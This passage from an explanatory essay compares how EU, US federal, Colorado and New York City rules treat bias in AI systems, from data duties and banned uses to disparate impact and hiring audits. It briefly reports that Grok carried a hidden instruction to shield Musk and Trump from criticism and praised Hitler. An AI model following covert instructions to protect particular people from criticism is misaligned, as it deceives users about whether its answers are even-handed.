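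The same amendment made it easier to look for bias. European privacy law tightly restricts the use of data about people's ethnic origin, religion or health. A new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk AI systems use such data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, and extends the permission to deployers and to the makers of other AI systems. They must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Researchers who studied American tax audits had to estimate taxpayers' race from names and neighbourhoods, so a permission like this could make a difference. But deployers and the makers of other systems don't have to use it.

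Organisations must also delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. Deman (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, a student paper in a series run by Stanford and the University of Vienna, objects that monitoring for bias never really ends, so it is hard to say when a bias has been corrected. Amsterdam's experience supports her, because the city thought it had corrected its model, but the bias then reversed in the pilot. Under the new rule, a city in that position might have to collect people's nationalities again to detect the reversal.

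### Uses that Europe bans

Article 5 of the Act bans some uses of AI outright, and for most of them accuracy is no defence. Employers and schools, for example, may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that sold an emotion detector for judging office workers' moods would break the law even if the detector were equally reliable for every ethnic group. Article 5 also bans building face recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet. The full list is in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act.

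These bans fit the goal-centred view because they depend on what a system does to people rather than on the quality of its data, but they are narrower than many critics would like. Police may not use AI to identify people in public places in real time, except to find missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or locate suspects in serious crimes. This ban does not cover searches of stored pictures, the kind that British inspectors criticised in November 2026. The ban on predicting crime applies only to predictions based "solely" on profiling or personality traits. It would probably stop police from predicting who will offend with a classifier like the one Wu and Zhang claimed could recognise criminals by their faces. It might allow a program like COMPAS, which also uses a defendant's criminal record.

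The list also allows work on data. It bans systems that use faces or other biometric data to infer an individual's race, but it exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired sets of images. Researchers can therefore still label portraits by group to check whether a program fails more often on some groups, as Buolamwini and Gebru did.

Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also banned AI systems that make realistic intimate pictures of identifiable people without their consent. This harm doesn't depend on skew in the system, so a program that undresses men and women equally well is as illegal as one that works only on women, although the legislators stress that women in particular are the victims. The ban covers systems intended to make such pictures, as well as those that foreseeably produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. The legislators mention cleaning the data as one possible safeguard,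 so a company might have to change its training data to comply with a ban on a use.

Article 5 does less to restrict harmful business models. It bans AI that exploits people's age, disability or economic situation, but only if the system materially distorts their behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It might stop a payday lender from using software to find when each customer is too desperate to read the terms. But a lender that openly offers every group the same ruinous rate could argue that it hasn't distorted anyone's behaviour.

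It is too early to tell how well the bans work. They have applied since February 2025, but according to a 2026 review by the European Commission, the rules for enforcing them would not apply until 2 August 2026, and EU countries were still choosing the authorities responsible.

### Bias for engineers, discrimination for courts

Deman argues that the AI Act regulates bias but leaves discrimination to other laws. She reasons that because the EU passed the Act under a treaty article about the common market, it used the methods of product safety law, which work best on measurable properties. She treats bias as a computer science concept that engineers can express in numbers, and discrimination as a legal judgement that somebody was treated worse, or put at a disadvantage, because of a protected characteristic and without good reason. She concludes that a provider could meet every requirement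 of the Act and still sell a system that discriminates.

Article 9, which requires providers to manage risks, supports her conclusion. As Deman explains, it covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If claimants are harmed because a benefits office wants to pay out less money, the software provider may have no design change that would help, and the article then doesn't cover the risk.

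She also finds that the Act regulates systems one at a time, so it can miss bias that several systems produce together. Suppose a bank's program slightly lowers the credit scores of people in poor districts. A landlord's program then uses those scores and deducts more points for the same addresses. Each deduction might look small enough to be acceptable, but together they could prevent someone from getting a flat.

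Deman draws the line between bias and discrimination too sharply. Article 10 requires providers to look for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, so their engineers need some idea of what courts would forbid. She also sets aside the clauses on design choices and assumptions because they impose no direct duty about discrimination. But those clauses come closest to covering the choice of target variable, which she lists elsewhere as a source of bias.

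Her main conclusion still seems right, and it matters most to someone who wants to bring a case. European law forbids indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage without a legitimate reason. An applicant whom the shop chain rejected because of her long bus ride would first have to present facts suggesting that the rule disadvantages, say, people of her ethnic origin, and only then would the chain have to justify it. To present those facts, she would need to know how the software treated hundreds of other applicants.

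The Act gives her a right to a "clear and meaningful explanation" of the decision about her. The explanation comes from the deployer, which may not understand the software, and it probably wouldn't include other people's results. She can't demand technical documents, though national authorities can. The European Commission proposed a separate law that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, but announced in February 2025 that it intended to withdraw the proposal.

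### Who decides what counts as discrimination?

*Beyond Debiasing*, a report by Balayn and Gürses, researchers at Delft University of Technology, made a different objection when the Act was still a proposal. It argues that rules about debiasing let companies, "and not lawmakers", decide what counts as discrimination and how much correction is enough. European Digital Rights, an association of campaign groups, commissioned the report.

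Amsterdam's original model illustrates their reasoning, because it was biased against non-Dutch applicants by one measure and against Dutch applicants by another. A law that requires developers to correct bias without specifying a measure lets them decide which group needs help. Amsterdam's elected government made this choice and published it, but a private company could make it without telling the public.

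The final Act resolves this only in part. It refers to discrimination that EU law prohibits, which leaves the final decision to courts, but courts can rule only when somebody sues, and claimants have trouble getting the evidence. Technical standards could narrow companies' discretion, but their delay helped to postpone the Act.

Balayn and Gürses propose that anyone who checks a system for discriminatory effects should also assess its overall objectives. At the IRS, an ordinary bias check would compare how often the agency audits Black taxpayers and other taxpayers. A check of objectives would also compare different goals the agency could use to choose whom to audit, as Elzayn and colleagues did in their simulations.

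An auditor has no authority to decide what a tax agency is for. Legislators and ministers decide that, and a company's owners decide what the company is for, within the law. But an auditor could report how each objective would affect different groups and leave the choice to the people responsible for it, who would then at least know they were making one.

In *The EU AI Act in Development Practice*, Hollanek, Pi and colleagues (2025) criticize the Act for assuming that the system will be built. Under their toolkit for companies, a team would define its problem, consider whether injustice contributes to it, and show that AI would work better than the alternatives. The team would also ask who gains and loses power, because the researchers think a system can do harm even when it is free of bias. Amsterdam's Participation Council wanted the city to ask much the same questions. However, the toolkit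 is voluntary, and a team whose jobs depend on a product will usually conclude that the product is needed.

There is a good case for technical duties despite these objections. An inspector can check whether a company tested its model on older workers, and people who disagree about what a just society looks like can still agree that the company should run that test. Such duties also apply before a system harms anyone, whereas a discrimination case begins afterwards and can be expensive. After Buolamwini and Gebru measured accuracy gaps in companies' systems, the companies narrowed them within months. Even Balayn and Gürses accept debiasing for the narrow range of problems it suits. The critics do show, however, that a company could satisfy such duties without anyone examining what its system is for.

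### The American order on "woke AI"

President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, attributes bias in AI to developers who sacrifice accuracy to an ideology, above all "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). One of its examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and America's founders, because its makers had trained it to put diversity first.

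The order requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful when people ask for facts or analysis, and to be politically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. If an agency cancels a contract because a company broke these terms and didn't fix the violation, the company must pay for removing the model.

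This applies the goal-centred view to developers' politics, and Vice President Vance's speech of December 2026 made the same charge. The word "intentionally" limits what the order can achieve because it excludes any lean a model picks up from web text or raters' tastes. Grok's hidden instruction to protect Musk and Trump from criticism, however, fits the order's description well.

In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' spending, issued guidance requiring agencies to write the two principles into their contracts. Agencies must also ask sellers for documents such as a model description and an acceptable use policy, and have a way for users to report answers that break the principles. They had until March 2026 to change their purchasing procedures. The guidance relies mostly on disclosure, so a company can meet much of it by explaining how it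 shaped its model, without showing that the model is neutral.

In August 2025 Public Citizen and other campaign groups asked the budget office to keep Grok out of government under the order, citing its praise of Hitler among other things. The next month the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, agreed to offer Grok to them for 42 cents per agency. The deal came before the guidance, so it doesn't show how agencies apply the rules now, but it suggests that even an extreme political failure didn't prevent a sale.

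The order's neutrality is also open to question, because DEI is the only "dogma" it names. It defines DEI to include ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A model's explanation of the racial gap in tax audits might have to mention both, and the order does not make clear whether that explanation would count as truthful or partisan.

Some researchers had already rejected the idea that work on fairness is ideological. In *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, Smith (2025) responded to an earlier order from January 2025, which called for AI free from "ideological bias", and to the NIST instructions that followed. NIST had told partner scientists to prioritize reducing ideological bias and had dropped "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. Smith, who directs an AI research initiative at the University of California, Berkeley, cites measurements of bias. When people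 wrote to ChatGPT in varieties of English other than standard American or British, its replies showed 9% less comprehension and 15% more condescension. Image generators asked for financial analysts showed women in only 16% of pictures, although women hold 43.9% of those jobs in the United States.

Smith is right that these are findings, because anyone can repeat the experiment, whatever their politics. But someone still has to decide whether the pictures should match the workforce, as with image searches for "CEO".

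The two sides also have more in common than they admit. An image generator gets facts wrong when it draws a Black founder of the United States or when it draws almost no female analysts, and a government that applied its own demand for accuracy consistently would object to both errors.

### Judging by results

Another definition in American law treats the problem as unequal results without a good reason. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a company that required a school diploma or passes in general tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones, and the company couldn't show that they were related to doing the work well. The court ruled that this was illegal even without intent to discriminate. Lawyers call the rule disparate impact.

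Suppose 100 white and 100 Black applicants apply to the shop chain, and its software selects 50 white and 30 Black applicants for interview. The ratio of the two selection rates is 0.6, and federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The chain would then have to show that its criterion is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if it succeeded, the applicants could still win by identifying another criterion that serves the business as well with a smaller gap. If software that predicted sales instead of months in the job would select 42 white and 38 Black applicants, the ratio would be about 0.9, and the chain would have trouble defending its old target.

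A court can apply this test without deciding whether the data or the goal caused the gap. While looking for an alternative, it can also come to examine the choice of target variable, which a check of the data might miss. But the court will usually accept the chain's goal of making money. The rule also protects people on the basis of race, sex and similar characteristics, so it doesn't protect poor applicants as such, whom Zajko says the debate leaves out.

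The federal government has largely stopped enforcing the disparate-impact rule. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give enforcement as little priority as possible, and in December the Justice Department withdrew its regulations applying the rule to organisations that receive federal money. Congress wrote the rule into employment law in 1991, so a president can't abolish it there by order, and individuals can still sue. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed applicants over 40 to bring a joint claim that hiring software from the company Workday had screened them out. But private claimants can seldom force the kind of change the government did when it made Meta alter how it delivers housing ads.

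### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado tried to apply a similar idea to AI. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to avoid "algorithmic discrimination", including unintended unequal results. The law would have taken effect on 30 June 2026.

In April 2026 xAI sued to stop Colorado's AI law, mainly on free speech grounds. The Justice Department asked to join the case, its first intervention against a state's AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department said the law required companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology", as quoted by the law firm Proskauer. The federal government was thus using the diagnosis of bias behind its purchasing order to oppose a state-imposed duty to prevent unequal results.

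The Justice Department argued that the law "compels discrimination", according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. It reasoned that a company liable for unequal results has to make them more equal, and can do so only by treating people differently according to race or sex, which the Constitution restricts. The department also objected that the law exempted some discrimination intended to increase diversity.

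The argument's weak step is its claim that a company has no other way to reduce the gap. Giving Black applicants a lower pass mark would treat individuals differently by race, but the shop chain could instead predict sales rather than months in the job and judge every applicant by the same rule. The department could reply that choosing a rule for its racial effect is itself a decision based on race, citing *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a city that threw out a firefighters' exam because too few Black candidates had passed. But that city discarded results after people had studied for and taken the exam, whereas a developer who compares several targets before using any of them takes nothing away from anyone.

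Colorado's attorney general agreed to delay enforcement, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, and in May the legislature replaced the law without a court having settled the question. The 2024 version will never take effect, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026), so nobody can say whether it would have reduced discrimination.

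Colorado's new law applies from 1 January 2027 to technology used in "consequential decisions", according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also no longer need a risk-management programme, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group. Instead, companies must tell people about AI-assisted decisions and explain them, much as American lenders have had to do with credit reports since 1970. Developers and deployers also can't use a contract to pass responsibility for discrimination claims to each other, Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports.

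The new law treats the problem mainly as one of secrecy. An explanation helps an applicant whose file contains a mistake, because she can ask the company to correct it. It helps much less when the system's target is skewed. The company could truthfully tell each of a thousand rejected applicants that they live too far away, and none of them would learn that most of the others were Black.

### New York City's audits

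Since July 2023, a New York City law has required employers that rely on certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The audit compares selection rates by sex and race, using the same kind of ratio as in the shop chain example. The law doesn't require employers to act on a bad result.

Few employers appear to have published audits. Lucas Wright of Cornell University and his colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18. Most of the others weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. That supports Balayn and Gürses's worry about leaving such decisions to companies. Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and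 found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. It is not known whether the published audits made hiring fairer, because nobody has compared applicants' chances before and after.

### What each duty leaves out

| Diagnosis | Legal duty | Who must act | What the duty can't reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty or skewed data | Examine data for bias and correct it (EU AI Act, Article 10, from December 2027 at the earliest) | Providers of high-risk systems | A purpose that does harm even with good data |
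| A harmful use | Don't sell or use the system (EU AI Act, Article 5) | Providers and deployers | Harmful uses that aren't on the list |
| Developers' ideology | Supply truthful and neutral models, or disclose the judgements built into them (US order of July 2025) | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies | Political leanings that nobody intended |
| Unjustified unequal results | Justify the practice or adopt a fairer alternative (disparate impact) | Employers and others covered by civil rights laws | Harm that falls on every group alike, or on poor people as such |
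| Secret decisions | Tell people about AI-assisted decisions and explain them (Colorado, from January 2027) | Mainly companies that use AI for important decisions | Patterns that no single applicant can see |
| Unmeasured gaps | Publish a yearly bias audit (New York City) | Employers that use certain hiring tools | Gaps that an employer publishes but doesn't correct |
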